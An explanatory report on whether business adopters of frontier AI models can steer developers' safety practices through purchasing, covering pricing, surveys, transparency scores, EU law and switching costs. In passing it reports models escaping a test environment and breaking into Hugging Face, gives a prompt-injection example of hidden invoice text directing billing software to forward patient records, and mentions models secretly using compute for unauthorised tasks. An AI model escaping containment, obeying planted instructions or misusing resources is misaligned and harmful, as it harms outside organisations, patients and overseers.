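# Can the companies that build on frontier AI models influence how those models are developed?

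## How companies buy access to frontier models, and what would make their choices a governance lever

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them. Most business customers never hold a copy of the model. They send text to it through an application programming interface (API) and pay for each answer, while the model runs on machines that the developer or a partner controls. An adopter is a company or public body that uses a developer's model in its own operations or products.

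Adopters now spend tens of billions of dollars a year this way. The question is whether that spending gives them influence over how developers train, test and release their models, and above all over how carefully they do so.

### From developer to user

Suppose a company writes billing software for hospitals and builds it on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Such a company is an integrator, meaning it puts a developer's model inside a product and sells it. It could buy Claude directly from Anthropic, but it may well already rent servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which all resell Claude to their cloud customers. If it buys Claude through one of them, the hospital pays the integrator, the integrator pays the cloud company, and the cloud company pays Anthropic. The hospital clerk who types a question into the software may not know whose model answers it.

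Companies commonly buy access to frontier models through cloud companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, the cloud companies bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic, and these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that the fee was about 16 cents on the dollar in 2025. Anthropic's IPO prospectus describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

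Some adopters add another intermediary, such as the routing service OpenRouter, which offers more than 300 models from over 60 providers through a single interface (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025, *State of AI*).

Each intermediary takes a cut and stands between the adopter and the developer. An integrator that buys Anthropic's models through Amazon would take a complaint about Anthropic's testing to its account manager at Amazon. Amazon, which sells a rival model, then decides whether to pass the complaint on to Anthropic.

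### What the meter measures

Developers charge for API access by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of a word. They charge several times more for output tokens (what the model writes) than for input tokens (what the customer sends). Output includes the reasoning tokens that many models generate before they answer, so longer reasoning costs the customer more.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's top generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the billing software sends 20,000 tokens of coding rules and patient records and asks for a 1,000-token summary, the input costs 16 cents and the output 4 cents, for a total of 20 cents. If 18,000 of the input tokens are the same coding rules every time, the integrator can have them cached, which means Anthropic stores them in processed form and charges $0.20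 per million to reuse them. The same request then costs about 6 cents.

Other price adjustments depend on what the customer asks for. Anthropic has charged half price for batch work, which the customer submits in bulk. For most of its recent models, it adds 10% to every token price if the customer requires processing within the United States. Customers who pay that surcharge are paying for a property of the service other than its intelligence. They are not offered a similar charge for more careful testing of the model.

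Customers who pay by usage have usually committed to very little. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay this way, and many contracts let the customer cut its use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic has been trying to move large customers into multi-year deals that offer cheaper tokens in return for a minimum spend they cannot cancel.

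The best current figure for how many businesses pay for AI comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment and can therefore see what its customers buy. In October 2026, 56.8% of them paid for AI, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The figure covers subscriptions as well as API tokens, so it is broader than API access alone. But it omits free tools, AI features inside other software, and how heavily each firm uses what it pays for, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Leaving out AI features inside other software excludes many hospitals like the one above, which pay for a model without any AI company appearing on their card statement.

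Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms either. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compared its own estimate of AI adoption in March, 50.4%, with a US government estimate of 18.9%. Ramp considers adoption surveys unreliable and reasonably prefers payment records, but a gap that wide is a reason to treat 56.8% as describing only Ramp's customers. Counting businesses also shows little about where the money comes from. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers.

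### What counts as a lever

A governance lever is a way for a person or organization to change how a developer trains, tests, secures or releases its models. They must intend the change and be able to predict which way the developer will move. One can test a purchase by asking whether the developer would have acted differently if the buyer had decided otherwise, and whether the buyer could have known in advance how.

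The definition applies whatever the buyer wants, so a customer uses a governance lever whether it gets a developer to add a safeguard (a restriction on what the model will do) or to remove one.

Plenty of commercial pressure fails this test. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most expensive model by far, and businesses bought less of it than expected. In its first month it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*. Some companies set cheaper models as the default for their staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that by September the average price businesses paid per million tokens had fallen 41% from its March peak, to $0.68. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at a price one-fifth lower than the previous version's.

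Customers probably contributed to those price cuts, along with competition between the developers and cheaper ways of running models. But the buyers were trying to save money, and the spending data contain no evidence that anyone at Anthropic tested a model differently as a result. This influence on sales shows that developers notice what customers do, which any lever would require, but it leaves open whether they would respond in the same way on safety.

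An adopter's dependence on a model also does not give it influence over the developer. A company that has rebuilt its work around one model has a lot at stake in how the developer behaves, and that may put it in a poor position to object. Dinneen and Vagle (2026) argue in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* that this imbalance could grow. Developers typically keep the right to amend their terms unilaterally, and they can reset those terms with each new model. They promise not to train on business customers' data, but customers have almost no way to check, because only the developer knows what went into the training.

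AI developers also depend on their customers. By Kahn's account, Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, and it must pay for much of this however little its customers use. It therefore badly needs them to stay. But its thousands of customers each decide for their own reasons, so their combined choices don't amount to a deliberate decision about how models should be developed.

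Developers also have leverage over their customers. Anthropic's price list for autumn 2026 marked one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as having limited availability, so Anthropic decided who could buy it, whatever they offered to pay. In a clearer example from Dinneen and Vagle, Anthropic would not supply Fable 5 to organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer keeps no copy of their requests, saying that its safety work required it to keep the data.

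Fable's data-retention rule seems to have cost Anthropic money. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions it among the reasons for a weak third quarter. If Anthropic dropped the rule to win over customers who object to it, their purchasing power would have led the company to monitor less.

### Leaving and complaining

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how customers discipline a supplier. He asks how a firm's managers find out that its quality has slipped. Some customers stop buying, which he calls exit. Others stay and complain, bargain or organise, which he calls voice.

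Exit, or customers leaving, is powerful because it costs the firm revenue, but managers have to guess why sales fell. They learn the reason when customers complain, which is called voice. Voice takes more effort than exit and works best when the customer could credibly leave, but it matters most where leaving is difficult or expensive.

Hirschman also saw that exit can fail to make firms improve. The customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they are the ones whose complaints would have been most useful had they stayed. And if every firm in a market has the same defect, unhappy customers may just move from one firm to another. Each firm then gains some customers as it loses others, and none loses enough to make its managers fix the defect.

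Metered API access makes a blunt form of exit easy, because an adopter can halve its use of a model overnight without telling anyone why. The developer sees usage fall but can't tell from that alone whether the cause was price, speed, a rival's new release or a safety scandal. Voice requires a conversation with someone at the developer who has authority over training or testing, and an integrator that buys through a cloud company may not even have a sales contact at the developer.

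### The argument in five premises

The case for adoption decisions as a governance lever rests on five claims.

1. Customers prefer developers that behave more safely.
2. Customers can tell which developers those are.
3. Customers can leave a developer or bargain with it.
4. Developers respond by changing how they build and test models, and not only how they sell them.
5. Where one of these fails, procurement rules can supply it.

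"Safely" in the opening premise could mean safe for the customer or safe for third parties. A model is safe for the customer if it is reliable and keeps data secure. It is safer for third parties if it is less likely to help someone attack them or to escape its developer's control. A customer may care a lot about the first kind of safety and hardly at all about the second.

The first four premises describe a market mechanism that works only if all four are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be only about 24%. The fifth premise concerns procurement rules, the conditions that governments and other large buyers attach to their contracts. In principle, these rules could replace any missing part of the mechanism by requiring buyers to consider outside testing, giving them a right to see the results, combining the budgets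 of many agencies, or prescribing the testing itself.

The company described earlier, which writes billing software for hospitals, might spend $2 million a year on tokens and be choosing between two developers, North and South. North has outside experts check how useful each new model would be to hackers, and doesn't release the model until they finish. South skips this check and charges 15% less.

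If the market mechanism works, the integrator wants the outside checks, sees from published reports that only North commissions them, signs with North and tells South why. South would then hear the same from enough other customers to start commissioning outside checks before it releases its next model.

Now suppose the integrator only cares whether the invoices come out right. South does invoices just as well, so the integrator chooses South to save $300,000. It would make the same choice if it cared about safety but couldn't tell the two developers apart because both publish similar pages about their commitment to it. In both cases, South profits from having skipped the checks.

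Or the integrator cares and can see, but it built its product on South's model two years ago, and switching would take its engineers eight months. It writes to South instead. A salesperson thanks it for the feedback, but South won't change its release schedule over $2 million.

In the failure that is hardest to spot from outside, the integrator leaves, sends a letter explaining why, and others follow. South's managers take the losses seriously. They cut prices, hire a head of customer trust and add a filter to the version they sell to hospitals, but they train and release the next model exactly as they did the last. The customers used both exit and voice, and South changed only how it sells its models.

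A rule might change the outcome in any of these cases. Suppose the hospitals are public, and their health authority will only buy software built on models that outside experts have checked. The integrator then has to care about those checks, whatever its own preferences, and South could lose all its customers that supply those hospitals at once. But if the authority accepts a signed statement from the developer as proof, South can sign one and carry on as before.

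## What customers want from a developer, and what they can see of its conduct

The first premise, that customers prefer developers that behave more safely, depends on who would bear the loss if something went wrong, the customer or third parties. Some risks would harm both.

### Whose loss it would be

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. For example, an attacker might send a hospital an invoice containing white text on a white background that tells the model to forward patient records to an outside address. If the hospital's billing software does so, the company that makes the software may lose the hospital's contract, so it has a strong reason to pay for a model that ignores such instructions. Such a model would also serve the patients' interests, though they have no part in the sale.

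The integrator's and the patients' interests also overlap on data leaks, though less closely. If the developer lets the integrator's requests leak, the integrator loses business secrets and the patients lose their privacy. The patients' loss affects the integrator only through lawsuits, contracts or press coverage.

Suppose the same model would also tell a stranger how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The billing company never asks such questions and isn't harmed when others do, unless it is affected by a resulting outbreak. A filter for these questions could even disrupt the company's work by wrongly blocking a pathology invoice.

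An accident inside the developer's own laboratory concerns buyers even less. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the harm fell on the companies whose systems they entered, and OpenAI's customers suffered only if they were among them. In ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change the way*, security specialists advised companies to find out where they use AI, restrict what their agents can reach and monitor what those agents do. None suggested choosing a supplier by how carefully it runs its tests.

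### What a safer supplier is worth to one buyer

In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit to people outside the transaction that causes it. Safety for third parties is mostly an externality, and the following calculation, which uses invented numbers, shows how badly that can distort a buyer's choice.

The billing company can save $300,000 a year by choosing South, which skips North's outside check for hacking risks. Suppose South has 5,000 customers of the same size. If all of them left for North, the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs the world $500 billion would fall by one percentage point. That is worth $5 billion a year on average, and one customer's share of it is $1 million. (South might only change its ways after losing some critical number of customers. Then a single departure usually achieves nothing and very occasionally achieves a great deal, and the average can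 come out about the same.)

The extra $300,000 the billing company pays therefore prevents $1 million in expected damage worldwide. But if the company makes up one five-millionth of the world economy and bears losses in proportion, its own share of that benefit is 20 cents. Even if hackers target hospital suppliers so heavily that its exposure is a thousand times higher, its share is $200.

Let *c* be the extra price, *B* the expected harm that the purchase averts for everyone, and *s* the buyer's share of that harm. The world gains if *B* > *c*, but a buyer that considers only its own losses pays only if *sB* > *c*. With these figures, the billing company would pay out of self-interest only if a single purchase averted $1.5 trillion of damage.

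On these numbers, the customers could not fix this by agreeing to move together. All 5,000 would pay $1.5 billion extra between them. Because they bear only a thousandth of the losses, they would get back $5 million of the $5 billion benefit, and the rest would go to people who buy nothing from either developer. Joint buying may give customers more bargaining power, but nearly all of the losses would still fall on other people.

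This calculation leaves out several things that might make a company pay anyway. One is the overlap between the two kinds of safety. A model that secretly uses computing power for unauthorised tasks adds to the customer's bill, and would also worry anyone concerned about losing control of AI. Customers who punish this behaviour for selfish reasons push the developer to change it, which helps everyone. This pressure works well against faults that show up in the product on sale, but not at all against accidents in the laboratory or help with weapons. The two kinds of safety can also conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points to research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy, and buyers tend to want accuracy most.

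Liability works by raising *s*. If a court would make the billing company pay for leaked patient records, the company will treat the patients' loss as its own. But the court would have to trace responsibility for the damage to the company. In the calculation, another customer of South carries out the attack, so the billing company would be unlikely to have to pay.

A company might also worry about its reputation if a newspaper named it as a customer of South after an attack. If switching lowers the chance of that scandal by one percentage point a year, the scandal would have to cost the company $30 million to justify paying $300,000 a year to avoid it. A loss that large seems unlikely for one customer among 5,000, especially when the hospital clerk doesn't know whose model is in the software.

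Staff and owners may care what happens to other people. In the example, it would be enough if they were willing to give up 30 cents of their own money to prevent a dollar of harm to strangers. That is not extreme altruism, but a company willing to spend $300,000 on the safety of strangers could spend it in other ways, such as on safety research that every developer can use.

Large investment funds also have a financial reason to care, because they own shares in nearly every listed company. If listed companies bore 40% of the world's losses, the switch would save them $400,000 in total and cost one of them $300,000, so a fund that held them all would gain overall. But the fund would first have to learn about the contract, and few investors seem likely to ask which model a billing company uses.

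### How businesses report choosing

Surveys give some idea of what business buyers want, but most come from organisations with an interest in the answer. Menlo Ventures (2025), whose findings on why companies change supplier appear in heise online's *Changing of the guard*, invests in Anthropic. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) wrote *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI. The respondents to the investment firm ICONIQ's *2025 State of AI Report* (2025) included some of its portfolio companies. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) and Futurum's *AI Expertise Beats Price* (2025) come from firms that sell research.

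| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | 500 managers at US companies with 5,000 or more staff, out of 3,003 respondents in all, July 2026 | Which of 12 factors are "very important" in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms? | Accuracy and quality of outputs 78%; security, privacy and data handling 75%; legal, risk and compliance requirements 73%; total cost of ownership 52% |
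| ICONIQ | 265 executives at software companies building AI products, April 2025 | Top three considerations when choosing a foundation model for a product | Accuracy 74%; cost 57% |
| Menlo Ventures | 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and startups, June and July 2025 | Reasons for changing supplier | Performance 61%, price 36%, security and compliance 22%, as heise online reports |
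| Futurum | 876 decision-makers, published June 2025 | Criteria for selecting an AI vendor | Expertise with AI 52%; data handling and privacy controls 51%; price 45%; regulatory compliance expertise 17% |

Morning Consult asked about platforms such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise, which companies mostly buy for their own staff, while ICONIQ's respondents were choosing models to build into products. Both groups put accuracy first. Cost ranked second in ICONIQ's survey and again in its December 2025 follow-up, *2026 State of AI* (2026), but eighth of 12 among the largest companies in Morning Consult's sample.

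Security ranks high in most of these surveys, but it means the security of the buyer's data. ICONIQ's survey offered ten considerations, including privacy, latency, vendor lock-in and whether the seller had passed a standard security audit. None concerned harm to people other than the buyer and seller, so an executive who worried about weapons could not select that concern. ICONIQ presumably based the list on what buyers talk about, so the omission is weak evidence that they seldom raise such harms.

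"Trust" has a similarly narrow meaning. Wang and colleagues asked 100 executives at very large companies and concluded that trust in frontier developers was rising. Their evidence included the share of companies comfortable using models hosted by the developer itself, which rose from about 40% in March 2024 to about 80%. A company can be comfortable with where its data is held without having an opinion on how the developer tests for dangerous abilities.

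Loosely worded survey options can make demand for safety look larger than it is. Willison (2024) quotes an earlier Menlo survey in which companies changing models most often cited "security and safety considerations", at 46%, just ahead of price. That figure does not separate companies concerned about safety from those concerned about data breaches. In the 2025 survey, 22% chose "security and compliance". Because the wording changed, the two figures are not good evidence of a trend.

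Companies also do less about security than their stated concern suggests. In ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), which draws on more than 300 executives building AI products, 21% of companies tested their products by deliberately attacking them, and fewer than half (44%) had some way of detecting prompt injection, even though it harms the buyer directly.

Deloitte (2026) reports that 77% of the companies it surveyed call the location of AI development a key factor in choosing new technology. This shows that facts about the developer, as well as the product, can influence a purchase when buyers have a reason to care about them and can easily find them out. The preference about location is unrelated to how carefully a developer behaves.

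The first premise therefore holds up well for safety that protects the customer. These surveys don't test whether it holds for safety that protects third parties, and the arithmetic gives little reason to expect much demand for that.

### Buying what one cannot inspect

The second premise is that customers can tell which developers behave more safely. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof analysed markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not, using second-hand cars as his example.

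Suppose half the cars for sale are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are lemons worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer at most the average, $7,000. The owners of good cars, who won't sell for less than $8,000, leave the market. Buyers work out that only lemons are left, and the price falls to $4,000. Buyers who would have paid $9,000 for a good car can't find one.

North is like someone selling a good car that buyers can't tell from a lemon. Its outside checks cost money, and customers who can't distinguish it from South won't pay extra for them, so North can either absorb the cost for as long as its owners allow or drop the checks. Its problem is worse than the car seller's in one way, because the buyer of a lemon usually finds out within months and can warn others. South's customers may never find out whether anyone tested the model, since the invoices come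 out right either way.

Sellers of good cars can respond by offering proof, and AI developers do this mainly through the system card, a report they publish alongside a new model. It describes what the model can do, which dangers the developer tested for and which safeguards it added. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) finds that developers publish a wide range of tests of abilities and risks, but often describe their methods in too little detail for anyone else to repeat the work. Only some developers let outsiders evaluate a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader cannot easily tell whether a good score reflects ability or memorized answers.

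Customers will find it harder to compare two developers than to read about one. Stanford HAI notes that developers rarely report how frontier models score on standard benchmarks for responsible AI. A buyer comparing two developers' system cards may find that the developers ran different tests and explained them differently.

Most buyers seem to judge models by things other than the developer's conduct. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* that companies used public rankings such as LM Arena as a first filter and then ran their own trials. LM Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so a developer could climb the ranking without testing its models for any dangers.

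### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic attempt to compare what developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run it, and its latest edition came out in December 2025. They score developers on 100 indicators, each worth a point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards. Several concern the developer's conduct, including whether it names the outside organisations that evaluated the model before release and whether it discloses its risk thresholds.

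The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. They scored 13 of them, and for six of the 13, including Anthropic, they collected the information themselves. The companies could then clarify their practices and add disclosures.

The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. According to Stanford HAI, xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or any steps to reduce those risks.

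The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the drop overstates how much less developers disclosed, because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The scores also offer some evidence of how reputation affects large developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a very high one.

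Other results give more support to the idea that customers matter. Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose far more than the rest, and Stanford CRFM gave them about five times as many points for disclosing what goes into their models. Business customers may ask for this information and get it, or smaller sellers such as Writer and AI21 Labs may disclose more because they are less well known. The Index's data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

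Large companies have not favored the most transparent developers, however. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 78% were using OpenAI's models in production and 44% Anthropic's, and both developers are in the middle group for transparency. Those buyers may value transparency, but if so, they give more weight to having the most capable model.

A high score shows that outsiders can find out more about what a company does, including what it does badly. A company could score well without being careful, since it could earn the point for risk thresholds by publishing very lax ones.

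### What European law gives to integrators

The European Union has tried to fix part of the information problem through its AI Act, which requires the developer of a general-purpose model to supply documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 53* says the documentation must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help them meet their own duties under the Act.

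Prighter's *Annex XII* reproduces the list of minimum contents, which begins with the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policies, its release date and methods of distribution, and how it interacts with other hardware and software. An engineer would want all of this before building a billing product, but it would be much less useful to someone choosing between North and South by how they behave.

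Information about how a developer built its model goes mainly to the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must keep technical documentation that includes details of the development process and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers also have a duty to inform integrators, but it allows them to protect trade secrets. According to Steptoe (2024), this duty generally does not apply to models under a free and open-source licence.

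The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

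A customer benefits from this even without seeing the documents, because a developer that knows an inspector may read its files has a reason to keep them in order. But the regulator, not the customer, can act on what they contain. The hospital gets less than the integrator because this duty is owed to companies that build AI systems, and the hospital only uses one.

### Not knowing which service one has bought

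Some customers have trouble telling which model they are using, let alone how its developer behaved. This is mainly a problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so dozens of companies may sell access to a model under the same name.

In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured such services in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a Chinese platform that sends customers' requests to competing hosts. Twenty-three hosts offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. For popular models, most listed prices were within 5% of the official one, but the services differed in speed, reliability and how much text they could take in at once. Some hosts answered a failed request with a success code and an empty reply, so the program receiving it could not tell that anything had gone wrong.

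Hosts can also change the model itself. They can store its parameters at lower precision to save money, or add their own safety filters, and still list it under the same name. Li and colleagues did not test whether each host was running the original model. Several of the researchers also belong to the team behind AI Ping, whose business depends on hosts differing from one another. Still, their findings on price fit Akerlof's account fairly well, since buyers can't use price to judge quality when nearly every host charges the same.

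Customers also risk being given a different model from the one they pay for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 paper on auditing model APIs, describes how a host could send some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise test questions and use the real model only for those. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for substitution among unofficial resellers, which offer frontier models cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell them. They tested 24 services from three resellers by comparing the style of the answers with that of known models, and eleven failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers.

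Those resellers are very different from the ordinary corporate market. Zhang and colleagues excluded documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure, and a hospital supplier that buys Claude through Amazon has much less reason to suspect that the model is fake.

Checking which model a host is running is also becoming easier. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method that uses only the returned text and counts answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to produce. When a host diverted one request in ten to another model, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged honest hosts at most about 7% of the time. Customers with enough technical skill may soon be able to verify which model they are using, but this would not tell them how its developer made it.

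### Why testing the product does not reveal the developer's conduct

The billing company could test North's and South's models as thoroughly as it liked before buying. It would learn a good deal about whether the models get invoices right and resist simple prompt injections, but much less about rare failures. If 10,000 representative test requests produce no bad behaviour, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 50 million requests a year, there could still be up to about 15,000 failures.

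More testing narrows that range, but it can't reveal everything a developer does. An API's responses depend on the finished model and the software around it, and much of a developer's conduct affects neither. Two developers could sell models that give identical answers, even though one guarded its model against theft and the other left copies on poorly secured machines. One might have stopped training to investigate a warning sign, found nothing and carried on, while the other never looked. Customers also can't send requests to models that a developer hasn't released.

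Internal tests are particularly hard to judge from outside, because developers may run them on a different version of the model from the one they sell. OpenAI had switched off the usual safety restrictions on the model involved in the July break-in to measure the model's hacking ability, as the security executive Darren Guccione explains in SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face*. Anthropic, whose models also entered outside companies' systems during tests, told ITPro that they ran without the safeguards it applies to models on general release. A customer testing either company's product would have used a version with safeguards on, and the results would not have shown whether the developer's test environment was properly sealed.

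## Whether adopters can leave, and what makes them do so

The third premise is that customers can leave a developer or bargain with it. The customers that can bargain seriously are mainly the 1% of businesses that supply most of the developers' revenue, but a customer of any size can leave if it can bear the cost of moving.

### What it costs to move

Suppose the billing company moves its software from South's model to North's. Pointing the software at a different API might take an afternoon. Most of the switching cost (the money, time and quality the company loses by moving) comes from everything it has built around South's model.

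One part of this is the prompts, the standing instructions that go with each request. The company's engineers developed theirs by trial and error on South's model, and North's may respond differently to the same words, for instance by leaving a billing code blank where South's would have guessed. To catch such differences, the company needs evaluations, in this case a few thousand old invoices with known correct answers. With these it can compare the two models within days instead of learning about the differences from hospitals' complaints. Good evaluations cost money to build, but they make every later switch cheaper.

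Integrations take longer to switch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists the permissions, credentials and links to other software that a company has to set up again when it changes developer. Chat histories, and the personalisation built on them, don't transfer easily either. Hospitals and banks also want documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable, so the billing company may need each hospital's approval before a new developer handles patient records. Staff who use a model directly also get used to it, so a programmer who has spent a year learning what one coding tool does well will be slower for a while with another.

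Contracts seem to matter less. Ramp reports, based on what businesses have told it, that customers have more bargaining power than OpenAI and Anthropic. Few contracts commit customers to unusually high spending, and the developers are willing to discount those that do. Anthropic's push for multi-year deals could change that.

If moving from South to North takes three engineers eight months, and each costs $200,000 a year, the company spends $400,000 on the move and then pays the extra $300,000 a year that North charges. A company going the other way would spend the same $400,000 and recover it from South's lower price in 16 months. That is a long time in this market. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that the most-used model on the routing service OpenRouter typically kept its place for only a few months.

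### Paying several developers at once

Many companies have already done part of this work, because they pay more than one developer. According to Kharazian's October figures for Ramp's business customers, 56.8% paid for AI, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. For these figures to be consistent, at least 28.6% must have paid both developers. That is at least half of the businesses that paid for AI, and it means at least 70% of those that paid OpenAI already have an account with its main rival.

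A company can have an account with a second developer without being able to run its business on that developer's models. Demirer and colleagues also studied companies that buy models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these companies used a single model for over 90% of their usage. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most were experimenting. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so the second model often came from the same developer as the first.

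The overlap also makes departures hard to see, because a company that pays both OpenAI and Anthropic can move nearly all its work from one to the other and still count as a customer of each. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that about 4% of each developer's business customers cancelled every month, and that about 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Anthropic was growing mostly because OpenAI's customers added it. In May, Ramp (2026) relayed a figure that 43% of Anthropic's customers had "switched" from another vendor, but with this much overlap many of them probably kept the old vendor too.

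### What routing software changes

Routing software sits between a company's product and the models, and translates each request into the format the chosen model requires. The company can then switch models by changing a setting. If one developer's service fails, the router can send the request to another developer's model.

Ramp's *Introducing Router.com* describes a router that can run shadow tests. It copies a sample of real requests to a candidate model while the current one keeps serving users, so a company can compare cost and speed on its own work before moving any requests. Customers can also choose up to three benchmarks, weight them, and have the router send requests to whichever model scores best. Another setting sends routine steps to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. In one coding task, OpenAI's cheaper Luna model handled 58 steps and its flagship, Sol, handled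 the last five.

Ramp sells this router, so it gains when companies switch often. Its claim that switching between models is getting "easier and easier" is still plausible, because a router removes much of the integration work. The billing company would still have to check its prompts, build its evaluations and get its hospitals' approval.

Routers also move business without anyone making a decision about a developer. Suppose the billing company's router shifts a tenth of its requests from South to North because North answered faster that week. South loses revenue, but nobody at the billing company has judged its conduct, and South would be wrong to infer that they had. The company could use the same software to drop South within minutes for skipping outside checks, but someone would have to decide to do so. Easier switching gives customers more influence over whatever they already care about,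 which the surveys suggest is mostly accuracy, cost and the security of their own data.

### How strongly customers react to price

Price is a useful test of whether customers will leave, because nearly all of them care about it and can see it. Economists measure customers' response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use that follows a 1% change in price.

Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. They compared each model's price with its total use and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06. They concluded that demand is fairly insensitive to price, and that developers of closed models keep considerable pricing power for important work.

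The flat line does not show that customers are insensitive to price, because expensive models also tend to be better. Suppose one model costs $2 per million tokens and another costs $1, and that halving the price of either would double its use. If the two were equally good, the $1 model would get twice as much use. But if the $2 model is good enough that customers would use it twice as much at equal prices, both get the same use. A chart of the two would then show a flat line, even though customers respond strongly to price.

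More generally, suppose log(use) = *a* − *β* log(price) + *q*, where *β* is customers' true sensitivity to price and *q* is the model's quality. If *q* rises by *δ* for each unit increase in log(price), a line fitted to log(use) against log(price) across models has a slope of *δ* − *β*. A slope near zero shows only that *δ* and *β* are about equal.

*Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier paper by Fradkin, points out that separating the two requires seeing what happens when a given model's price changes. Developers of closed models rarely change a model's price after launch, so Demirer and colleagues studied open-weight models, which many companies host at different and changing prices. They looked at how use moved between hosts when one became cheaper.

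Differences in quality between models had hidden much of the response to price. Comparing all models and hosts on the same day gave a price elasticity of −0.55, while comparing only hosts of the same model gave −1.08. Also allowing for lasting differences between hosts and for daily swings in each model's popularity gave −1.11, which means a host that cut its price by 10% would get about 12% more use. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to −1.5. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, partly on price, so some of the response comes from its algorithm rather than from customers.

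A customer that changes host keeps the same model and prompts. Moving from OpenAI to Anthropic takes more work, so customers probably respond less to price differences between developers than to those between hosts, at least in the short run. The response could be larger in the long run, because companies need time to rebuild their products.

How much customers could achieve by leaving depends heavily on which study's estimate applies. Suppose customers disliked South's missing checks as much as a 15% price rise. South would lose about 14% of its use with an elasticity of −1.11, but less than 1% with an elasticity of −0.06. If customers don't mind the missing checks, South loses nothing, however easily they can leave.

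### The move to cheap open-weight models

Since that study, customers on OpenRouter have shifted heavily towards cheaper models. Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter's tokens handled by the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in one week of January 2026 to 23% in one week of July. This seems to fit Aubakirova and colleagues' expectation that customers would become more sensitive to price as open-weight models caught up in quality.

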